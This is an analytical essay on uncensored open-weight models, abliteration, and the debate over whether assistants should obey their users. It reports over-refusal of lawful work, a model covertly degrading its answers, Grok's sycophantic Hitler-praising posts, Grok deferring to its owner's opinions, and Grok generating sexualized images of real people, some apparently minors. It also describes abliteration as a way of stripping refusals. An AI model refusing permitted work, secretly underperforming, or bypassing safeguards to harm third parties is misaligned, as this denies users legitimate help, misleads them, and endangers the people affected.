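# Uncensored AI Models and the Argument That Assistants Should Serve Their Users

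## What AI assistants refuse, and the complaint that they refuse too much

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok do most of what people ask and refuse the rest. Few people object when an assistant refuses to help plan a bombing, but other refusals have annoyed many users. Some people who build or sell AI models have responded by arguing that an assistant should do what its user asks, and should not refuse on behalf of other people or society. Eric Hartford publishes models that seldom refuse, xAI sells Grok as an assistant that refuses less than its rivals, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promises an AI that works for one person's goals. The dispute is about whose interests an assistant should weigh when a user's request may affect someone else.

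The user is the person typing. The developer is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Between them there is often a system owner, such as an airline that runs the model on its website and gives it standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's first message. (OpenAI calls such a business a developer and Anthropic calls it an operator, which causes some confusion.) A third party is anyone the answer affects other than the user and the company providing the model.

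A refusal occurs when a model declines to do what the user asked, either outright or by offering something else instead. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have met. Refusals can be sorted by whom they protect. An assistant that won't write a plan for two weeks without food is protecting the user. If it won't work out where a man's former girlfriend now lives, it is protecting her. If it won't print the full lyrics of a hit song, it is mostly protecting the developer, which the song's publisher might sue. The songwriter has an interest there too, so these categories can overlap, but they still show where the argument for serving the user is strong. Someone who thinks adults may run their own risks can object to the refused fasting plan, but that objection does not apply to the former girlfriend's case, because she never agreed to run any risk.

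### Why developers weigh other people's interests

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, listed among its aims preventing serious harm "to users or others" and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. These aims cover all three kinds of refusal. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, saying that as models take more consequential actions, they need judgment for situations that their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now means keeping to firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. A separate value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

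Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is a long statement of the character it tries to train into its model Claude. Anthropic wants the model to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", and compares it to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. An accountant like that works for the client but won't help the client cheat a business partner. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to act on instructions from certain people, including system owners and users, but also to weigh the interests of third parties, who can't give it instructions.

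Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defends needless refusals. Anthropic holds that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe and that too much caution is as real a risk as doing harm. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed "intellectual freedom" and committed the company to letting people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". The current Spec goes further in opposing paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. The assistant may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, says more bluntly that the assistant should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

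So where a choice affects mainly the user, OpenAI's stated position is already close to that of its critics. But the online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document, and other companies' models surely depart from their stated positions too. Finding out how much assistants over-refuse therefore requires testing them.

### Requests to break bad rules

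The early tests used requests that only look dangerous. XSTest (2024) consisted of 250 safe prompts that share words with unsafe ones. OR-Bench (2025) used 80,000 prompts and found that models that scored higher on safety also tended to refuse harmless requests more often (a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models).

In those tests the right answer is always to help. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) covers harder cases, in which the user really does want to break a rule, but the rule may not deserve to be obeyed. For example, the user might want to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families, or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. A model that refuses to help is treating a bad rule as if it were a good one, rather than misreading a harmless question.

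The three philosophers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 such requests, each in the voice of an ordinary person asking for help. The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and homeowners' associations. In most of the requests, the authority has no standing to impose the rule, the rule's content is indefensible, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. The rest are controls, in which the rule is fair, legitimate and properly applied, and a good assistant ought to decline. Automated checks removed cases that gave a model an independent reason to refuse, such as a plan involving forgery, and cases in which a politically moderate observer would not immediately see the injustice.

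Pattison and colleagues then gave the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, where a configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified the answers without information about which model had produced them. An answer counted as help if the user could act on it. Everything else counted as refusal, including what the researchers call deflection, which means offering sympathy, general information or a pointer to legal channels without bringing the user closer to what they asked for.

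By this measure, the models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade indefensible rules. Danger explains some of these refusals, since one of the automated checks flagged 57.4% of the requests as needing knowledge that is hazardous in its own right, such as how to break into computer systems. But the models still refused 59.6% of the requests that the check passed as safe. In 56.5% of all refusals, the models discussed what was wrong with the rule before declining to help. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers who checked a sample found that GPT-5.4 labeled responses as containing such a discussion too readily. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly with how it separated help from refusal.

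Models helped with 24.6% of the requests to evade bad rules and 4.2% of the requests to evade fair ones, so they tell the two apart to some degree. The requests about fair rules serve as a control. Without them, the first figure would measure only how compliant a model is, because a model that agreed to everything would get a perfect score on bad rules and would also help a tenant cheat an honest landlord.

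Grok 4 goes some way towards that program. It helped with 58.0% of the requests to evade bad rules, the highest rate in the study, and with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair ones. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive than the other models but no more discriminating. That is slightly harsh judging by the gap between the two rates, which is 24.5 percentage points for Grok 4 and 20.3 on average. But the ratio supports their conclusion, since Grok 4 was less than twice as likely to help against a bad rule as against a fair one, while the models overall were about six times as likely. The people whom fair rules protect have good reason to care about the 33.5%. The five configurations of GPT-5.4 erred the other way and helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests to evade bad rules. The researchers judged that Claude and Gemini did best, but no model combined a lot of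 help against bad rules with very little against fair ones.

In *Blind Refusal*, Philosophy of Computing's newsletter summary of the study, the researchers ask for models with "real normative competence", meaning the ability to grasp which expectations are appropriate in the first place. Such models would need to use more judgment, and a model with judgment will sometimes refuse its user, so the study doesn't support plain obedience to users.

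The 75.4% figure warrants some caution because the requests are invented and cover only obvious injustices, not contested rules. The researchers also deliberately left out users who wanted help drafting a complaint or consulting a lawyer. An answer that explained how to appeal against an unfair fine would therefore count as a refusal, even though many people would call it good advice. GPT-5.4 classified about 70% of the unhelpful answers as citing some harm separate from the rule, such as physical danger or legal trouble for the user. Pattison and colleagues think this rate is too high to be accurate, but some of those warnings must have been sound. The researchers also treat the user's story as true, whereas a real assistant hears only one side of a dispute, and a person dodging a fair rule will usually describe it as unfair. Some caution about such stories is reasonable, but it is hard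 to believe that it justifies refusing three-quarters of the requests.

### Requests to criticize governments

Laws against insulting a ruler are a clear example of rules that many people think do not deserve to be obeyed. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, examines these laws in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it tested ten commercial models from six companies, in part by asking each for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of the jurisdictions actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

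On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive group and 34% of those about the restrictive group. The Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so the laws in question did not apply to the person asking. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III in all five attempts for each, but refused all five requests for each of Xi Jinping and the King of Thailand. Some of its refusals cited a policy against criticizing any political leader.

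These results don't show why the gap exists. The Board lists possible causes, including biases in the training data, later training that shapes a model's values, deliberate restrictions, and any mixture of these. The reasons models give when they refuse don't settle the question, because they are unreliable explanations of the behavior. One refusal mentioned the safety of people who might use the flyer. That could reflect a trained concern for third parties, since a flyer can get someone arrested in some of these places, but it could equally be a stock phrase.

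Two details count against the simplest theory, that models have absorbed local law. Taiwan has robust protection for speech and yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The gap also disappeared for other kinds of request: models declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused nearly all requests that involved violence. Nor was the gap a necessity, since Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers or limericks about any jurisdiction. (The Board tested the underlying models in English with extra filters switched off, so the percentages may not match what people see in a chatbot app.)

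The study complicates the idea of protecting third parties, because a king mocked in a limerick is a third party affected by it. If developers want their models to weigh the interests of everyone affected, they must also decide which interests deserve weight, and a ruler's wish to avoid ridicule should get very little.

### Two complaints from 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on June 9, 2026. Its safeguards redirected certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model and notified the user. They also redirected harmless requests. Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management, acknowledged at the launch that this would happen at first. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

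Researchers were angriest about a further measure, even though Anthropic put the share of traffic affected at roughly 0.03%. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document described the measure, which applied to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well than it could, and the user would not know. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help without knowing it.

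Anthropic backed down within a day, and a spokesperson apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that businesses connecting to the model through its programming interface would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, defending it partly on the basis of its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems, and partly on national security grounds, since it did not want foreign adversaries to erode the American lead in chips and the software that runs them.

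Those are very different justifications for one safeguard, since the first protects the company's business and the second, by Anthropic's account, protects a whole country. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said that the affair strengthened the case of those who regard AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. A more modest objection is that outsiders cannot tell which motive was decisive. Whatever the motive, the secrecy was worse than an ordinary refusal, because a user who is plainly refused can try another model or argue the point, while a user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. The objection to secrecy holds even if assistants should often refuse for the sake of others.

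The other complaint comes from the Heartland Institute, an American organization known for disputing the scientific consensus on climate change. Donald Kendal, who directs one of its centers, described it in The Blaze (2026), a conservative outlet. A colleague was using Claude to design a website for the institute's climate conferences and asked for ideas to make the Heartland branding more prominent. Claude refused, saying that "the downstream effect would be making climate misinformation more polished and persuasive", but offered to help if it had misread the situation.

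Kendal's account is second-hand. It includes one reply but not the conversation that led up to it, the version of Claude involved, or a response from Anthropic. A single refusal would not establish a company policy. If the account is accurate, though, the refusal is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own warnings about excessive caution, since the request was for branding on a lawful website and involved no false statement about the climate.

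Kendal accepts that AI systems should refuse to help with fraud, violence or child exploitation material. But he rejects counting a message's power to persuade its readers as a harm to them, and he compares Anthropic to a power company that cuts off newspapers whose editorials it dislikes. The comparison is loose, because a power company does not help write the editorials, and an assistant asked to invent climate data would have good reason to decline. But it is fair enough for a request about logos and layout. Almost any help with a website makes its message a little more persuasive, so a developer that treats this as harm will end up deciding which lawful organizations may have a good website.

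## Eric Hartford and the makers of uncensored models

Eric Hartford publishes versions of open-weight AI models that seldom refuse requests, known as uncensored models. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model's trained parameters. Hartford would rather take decisions about refusals away from developers than have users complain to them and hope for better judgment next time. His essay *Uncensored Models* (2023) explains why he thinks these models should exist.

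Hartford explains that many developers fine-tuned their open chat models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples, using answers written by ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the models learned to refuse too. Hartford removed the refusals, along with answers he considered biased, and trained on what was left. Many makers now prefer abliteration, which alters a downloaded model's parameters so that it mostly stops refusing, without fully retraining it. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024.

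In the essay, Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and says that spreading bomb instructions is not a worthy goal. He argues that uncensored models should also exist, for four reasons. No single culture's values should bind everyone. Refusals get in the way of lawful uses. A model on someone's own computer should obey that person. And groups that want to add their own values need to start from a model that has none.

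### A model for every group

Hartford observes that ChatGPT generally reflects American popular culture, American law and progressive politics. He thinks Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other interest group deserve their own model. He has a point: when a model refuses to make a flyer mocking the King of Thailand for someone in Australia, as happened in the Oversight Board's tests, it is hard to say whose values it is applying. But a model built for devout Christians or Muslims would presumably refuse many requests, perhaps more than ChatGPT does, so wanting models with different values is not by itself a reason to want one without any.

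Hartford proposes what he calls composable alignment, which means starting from a model with no built-in values and letting each group add its own. This is sensible engineering, since adding rules to a compliant model is easier than overriding rules it already has. It is less clear that anyone has a model with no built-in values. A reader commenting on Hartford's essay asked how he could identify biased answers, and whether removing them would just add his own bias in another direction. The essay contains no answer. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, but calling an answer biased requires a view of what an unbiased one would look like. Hartford's description of ChatGPT as progressive gives some idea of his view.

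The base model also has its own leanings. When a user reported that a later Hartford model still wouldn't answer a test question about getting away with murder, a comment apparently from Hartford said that the training data had contained no refusals but the base model still had its opinions. So his method can produce a model that seldom refuses, but that doesn't mean the model has no values.

No one has to carry out the second half of the plan, either. *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*, Hartford and Fernandes's description of another such model, advises people to add their own "alignment layer" before offering it to the public, because the model will comply even with unethical requests. That is good advice, but a swindler can ignore it and use the same file that a church downloads to add its own values.

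In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested how much difference the missing layer makes by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs, whose survey is discussed below, quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier version of the paper.) Smaller models were sometimes as compliant as much larger ones. GPT-5 classified the answers, and on a sample of 300 its classifications of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time. Twenty models are a small sample of the 8,608 uploads Sokhansanj had collected, but a gap of about 60 percentage points is too large to put down to the choice of models. The test measured whether models would comply, not whether a phishing script, for example, would have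 fooled anyone.

The breakdown by type of request fits poorly with the argument from culture. The unmodified models often complied already with requests concerning Chinese rules on matters such as social stability. Removing refusals raised compliance least for biased content, but raised it from practically zero to more than 75% for harmful instructions, including phishing scripts. It therefore made a large difference on fraud, a subject on which cultures hardly disagree.

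### Novels, curiosity and bombs

Hartford argues from examples of lawful uses. A novelist may need characters who torture and murder, and many models won't help write them. Erotic role-play with a model is legal whether or not other people approve of it. Someone may also be curious about how to build a bomb, which Hartford rightly says is completely different from building one. The evidence that assistants refuse too many harmless requests supports his general argument.

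The examples involve different requests, though. A murder in a novel has to convince the reader, but the method doesn't have to work, so a model could help with every killing in *Game of Thrones* and still decline to provide a usable recipe for poison. The bomb question is harder because the curious person and the bomber type the same words. Refusing slightly inconveniences many curious people and may occasionally stop or delay someone dangerous. Hartford seems to accept that tradeoff for public chatbots. The same answer is no safer on a home computer, so his exception for home computers must depend on fewer people being able to get it there.

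That difference has since narrowed, partly through Hartford's own work. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Venice.ai, which sells online access to AI models, commissioned him to make an uncensored version of a model from the French developer Mistral. In a description reproduced in FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, the makers said they aimed to create "the most uncensored version" of that model and announced it as the new default for all Venice users. Venice reported that it refused 2.2% of the time. The makers later announced a successor, described in dphn's *Venice Role Play Uncensored*, as the new default.

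In a 2023 essay, Hartford wrote that popular public web services should resist dangerous questions. Venice is a public web service, so the Venice edition is difficult to reconcile with the essay, though he could reply that Venice is much less popular than ChatGPT or that he has changed his mind.

### "It's my computer"

Hartford argues most forcefully from ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he sees no reason why a model on his machine should decide when to answer him.

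This is a strong argument against refusals that protect the developer or the user, but a weaker one against refusals that protect other people, because owning a knife doesn't give anyone the right to cut a neighbor with it. Hartford agrees, and ends his essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter. The remaining dispute is whether holding the user responsible afterwards is enough, or whether the model should have limits as well.

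Hartford asked GPT-4 for a rebuttal, expecting more civility than his human opponents had shown, and published the exchange as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. It contains five objections. The best concerns his wish for every group to have its own model, and what should happen if the group is a hate group. The objection that a model without ethical training might give inaccurate answers is weak, because a model can refuse often and still get its facts wrong. Another objection is that Hartford's comparison of a model to a toaster fails because AI can have far-reaching effects on society. Cars, which are also on his list of tools, have such effects too, so this doesn't distinguish a model from the other tools.

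Unlike a knife, a model can supply knowledge its owner lacks, fit a plan to the owner's circumstances and suggest a fix when the plan fails. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a popular abliteration tool, told NPR that AI is more like a search engine. That comparison is closer, since search engines also turn up dangerous material, but they leave readers to understand it and put it together themselves. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism prevention, worries more about encouragement. He described abliterated models cheerfully praising the idea of making a bomb, and imagined the effect on someone with no other company. Ordinary chatbots can also encourage people in bad ideas, which is a risk that a knife or lighter doesn't carry.

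The car is an odd comparison for Hartford's side to use, because drivers need licenses and, in many places, insurance that pays the people they injure. The law also regulates how manufacturers build cars, including the brakes. When Hartford asked GPT-4 to argue his side instead, it also used the car, noting that society sets rules for driving and punishes those who break them. That argument supports controls on AI at least as well as it supports having none.

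Hartford responded briefly to the objections, allowing that both sides had some validity but calling his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". GPT-4 supplied the reasons on his side of the exchange: education and law enforcement should deal with misuse, restricting the tool might suppress speech, and people disagree about what counts as helpful. GPT-4 wrote both cases on request, so its endorsement doesn't support either one.

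Law enforcement gives third parties some protection, but it often acts late. Suppose the man looking for his former girlfriend uses an uncensored model at home. The threat of prison may deter him. If it doesn't, holding him responsible helps her only after he has turned up at her door. No company can see his request, because the model runs on his own computer, so the same privacy that suits the novelist puts the former girlfriend in danger. A victim of fraud may never learn who was responsible, let alone get the money back.

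On the other hand, one model's refusal protects her only if he can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Thousands of uncensored models are already available, and 10a Labs found that others had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, so deleting the original leaves copies in circulation. One more uncensored model therefore adds little danger unless it is more capable than the existing ones. That is a reasonable defense for someone publishing such a model now, but it didn't apply when the first ones were published.

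Weidmann also has an argument that doesn't depend on comparing models to tools. He says that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". He is right to worry about a handful of companies deciding what everyone else may ask. But that worry is mainly a reason for many people to have capable models, and ordinary people would lose very little power if those models refused to write phishing emails.

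### Whose will Dolphin extends

Hartford's best-known models are called Dolphin. In Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, the description that accompanies one of them, the group he founded tells the reader that Dolphin "belongs to YOU" and is "an extension of your will". The list of comparisons has grown to include a gun. (The group, since renamed Quixi AI, counts "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its values, after the American right to bear arms.)

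For businesses that want to put AI into their products, the same description includes complaints that companies like OpenAI change their models without warning, can see customers' queries and apply the same alignment to every customer. Dolphin, by contrast, "gives control to the system owner", who decides the model's values.

The essay's argument applies to someone running Dolphin at home, who is both the system owner and the user, but not to a business's customers. Cognitive Computations gives an example in which the owner has told Dolphin to write code only in the language Go. If a user asks for a program in Python, Dolphin should still write it in Go. That restriction is harmless, and a business may reasonably limit what its assistant does, but an owner could also tell the assistant to talk customers out of refunds they are due. Dolphin's makers promise that it won't impose its ethics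 on the owner, so the customer can't count on it to object.

A customer who resented OpenAI's values would then be dealing with the shop's values instead. It also becomes unclear who is responsible for the output, which matters to any third party it harms. Dolphin's makers tell "you" that you are the originator of anything it generates, but "you" could mean either the customer who typed the request or the business that wrote the instructions.

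### Counting the applications

It is difficult to find out how people use uncensored models, because so many run on private computers. 10a Labs examined the software people build on them. It identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on home computers, among Hugging Face uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, where programmers share code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. Dolphin powers 30% of these applications, mainly because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers it as standard.

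10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. These figures are less reliable than they look, because a single AI classifier did the sorting, no human checked its work, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The classifier put no application in a harmless category, although 16% of them process documents. The "malicious" category included fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include the erotic fiction that Hartford defends.

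The survey also counts software whether or not it does any harm. A malware generator that nobody uses has no victims, and a scammer can do a lot of damage with a general chatbot from the ambiguous group. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total. That is an average of seven each, so most of them probably have few users.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of criminal interest in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They found 32 listings related to uncensored models on underground forums, where experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial crime tools. They also found services offering sexual role-play, some of it involving children. Their total of 11,598 uncensored models includes ordinary base models that never had safeguards, so it is not comparable with 10a Labs' count.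 They also list all erotic role-play as a cybercriminal activity, which Hartford would dispute, with good reason, when it involves only adults.

NPR also reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. But the head of an AI security company said that such models are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals, and Hunter said that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. So both criminals and some of the people trying to stop them want these models. No one knows how many crimes would not have happened without them.

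### The refusals that builders keep

Even companies that advertise few refusals keep some. Nous Research publishes open-weight models called Hermes, which it describes as "neutrally-aligned". To measure refusals, Teknium, Jin and colleagues wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse (*Hermes 4 Technical Report*, 2025). A model scores by answering in 29 of the categories and by refusing in the other three, which are harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm.

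The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering, compared with 51.3 for Grok 4 and 11.3 for GPT-5. Because the score combines both kinds of category, it shows what the makers of Hermes 4 would like the model to do, but not how reliably it refuses in those three.

Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, sets similar limits on its models. It advertises AI that "doesn't say no", including for offensive cybersecurity work, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo for its article *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

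Hartford's essay makes no such exceptions for models on private computers, and the self-harm refusals fit badly with his view of ownership because they protect users from themselves. The rules about children and trafficking protect third parties, so by keeping them, these companies accept that a model should sometimes refuse its user for someone else's sake. Neither company has a similar rule for victims of fraud or hacking. If they justify this difference by saying that child abuse is far worse than a stolen password, they are right, but they are also weighing harms to outsiders against the user's wishes, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

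## Grok, sold as the assistant that refuses less

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, also keeps some refusals, although from the beginning it has sold its assistant Grok as one that refuses less than its rivals. Pringle (2023), in *Meet Grok*, quoted the launch announcement, which promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" and advised people who hate humor not to use it. The company also said that it wanted to empower its users, "subject to the law". Unlike Hartford's Dolphin, Grok runs on its developer's computers, and it has an account on X, Musk's social network, where it answers people in public. xAI can therefore see what users ask and change Grok's behavior for all of them at once.

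In a Fox News interview in April 2023, Musk said that other developers were "training the AI to lie" by making it politically correct, and that he would build an AI that sought the truth instead. He made a similar claim when Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, calling it "maximally truth-seeking" compared to its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

A model that refuses less isn't necessarily more truthful, since a model that answers everything may make up many of its answers. Musk has a point that if a developer trains a model to dodge true but unpopular answers, users may end up believing something false. But many refusals, such as declining to write a phishing email, don't involve the truth and mislead no one.

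Grok 4 helped with more requests than any other model in *Blind Refusal*, which was good evidence for the claim that Grok refuses less when that model was current. The claim about truth is harder to test, and xAI's own documents provide little support for it.

### What xAI tells Grok to refuse

xAI's safety framework, updated on December 30, 2025, sets out what the company calls its basic refusal policy (xAI, 2025). Its public models should decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others. They apply stronger safeguards to requests that could lead to mass violence, weapons of mass destruction or major attacks on infrastructure. xAI therefore agrees with OpenAI and Anthropic that an assistant should sometimes refuse its user to protect third parties, but differs on how often. Its policy is narrow because the harm must be criminal and severe and the intent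 must be clear. For example, it probably wouldn't require a model to refuse a man who asks where his former girlfriend lives, without saying why.

The next version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, widens the policy to cover users who plainly intend "criminal or dual-use activity". Dual-use work, such as research on viruses, can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, so taken literally, the new wording would require Grok to refuse to help vaccine researchers. xAI presumably doesn't mean that, since the sentence is in a passage about weapons, but the rule is strange for a company that complains about others' refusals.

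Developers usually publish their safety test results in a document called a model card or system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) followed in August and listed weapons, child sexual abuse material and self-harm among the subjects of xAI's safeguards. The inclusion of self-harm shows that xAI, like Nous Research, sometimes protects users from themselves.

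xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes how the company taught a later model the policy. xAI fine-tuned the model on examples that reason about when to refuse, then trained it further on both harmless and harmful requests so that it would learn where the boundary lies. To check the result, xAI gives the model requests that break the policy and has another model judge whether the first one helped.

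SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published in August 2026, reports that Grok 4.6 complied with only 0.93% of harmful requests in six languages. (xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and now also trades as SpaceXAI.) On a company test of hacking requests, it complied with 6.9% of those it was supposed to refuse, while three models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with between 22.8% and 35.7%. Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless tasks.

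That result doesn't establish that Grok is safer, because SpaceXAI wrote the test and decided which requests deserved a refusal, and its rivals may choose to refuse different ones. But in 2026 the company was advertising, at least for hacking, that Grok rejects requests other systems meet, a change from its 2023 launch, when xAI promised answers to questions that other systems reject.

The company also states that it will "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models", presumably with Anthropic's Fable 5 in mind. This is a good promise, but it doesn't limit how often a developer's model can refuse.

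The card reports an honesty test that pressures the model to lie and checks whether it still says what it believes. Grok 4.6 was dishonest 1.90% of the time, compared with 0.67% for Grok 4.5. xAI's December framework had set a loose limit for a company that sells itself on truth, requiring only a dishonesty rate below 50% on the original version of the test before a model could be released. Both models scored far below that limit.

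A good score also doesn't mean that a model's beliefs are true, because a model still passes if it states a falsehood it believes. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also had a section on "epistemic bias", which, judging by its name, is closer to Musk's complaint about political correctness, but the Grok 4.6 card has no such section.

### Instructions to offend

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and, four days later, apologized for the "horrific behavior". It blamed a change, live for 16 hours, to the code that gave the account its instructions, and said the underlying model was not at fault.

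According to xAI, Grok's instructions were to tell it like it is, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company said these lines led Grok to set aside its values in order to engage users, and to reinforce hateful views that others had already expressed in the same conversation. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

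This counts against the idea that a model freed from political correctness will tend towards the truth. Once Grok stopped avoiding offense, it followed its other instructions, which encouraged it to agree with the user. Musk's explanation is also an argument against plain obedience, even though he markets Grok on its willingness to answer.

Several instructions changed together, so the episode doesn't show that every blunt assistant will end up praising Hitler. The instructions about tone and engagement may have contributed more to the failure than the one about political correctness. A model told to be blunt and also to contradict users who are wrong might have behaved quite differently.

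### Looking up the owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a disputed question, such as abortion or immigration, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said before answering. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

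Willison found no instruction telling Grok to do this. He suspected that Grok had inferred it should do so from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on July 15, saying that Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI and then looked for the views of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok.

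Grok refused nothing here, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals. But users who asked for its view got its owner's view, and they could tell only by reading through the list of searches. Removing refusals therefore isn't enough to make an assistant serve its user, because it can still serve its owner.

If xAI's account is right, nobody ordered the searches. That makes the company look better, but it also means a model can come to favor its owner without anyone intending it. Users could at least see the searches. If xAI had instead trained Grok on Musk's posts until its answers matched his opinions, users would have had no such sign of his influence.

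Musk could fairly reply that every assistant reflects somebody's values, and that Claude reflects Anthropic's. But people can read and criticize *Claude's Constitution* before they ask Claude anything. Looking up one man's latest posts is a much worse way to decide what an assistant says about abortion.

### The sexualized images

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, TechSpot reported. From late that year, X users could ask Grok to edit photographs of real people, with prompts such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes" (AFP, *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, 2026). Grok's account would post the result publicly.

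Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. For *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), The New York Times used data from an analytics company to count the images that followed. Grok posted more than 4.4 million between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images from the later period through two AI models, one to find images of women and another to classify whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

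The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued unsuccessfully in 2023 (his appeal was pending in January), took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It judged about 65% of them to be sexualized, which implies around three million in all. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. The group found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000.

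AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a third count, based on more than 20,000 images. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Google's Gemini model.

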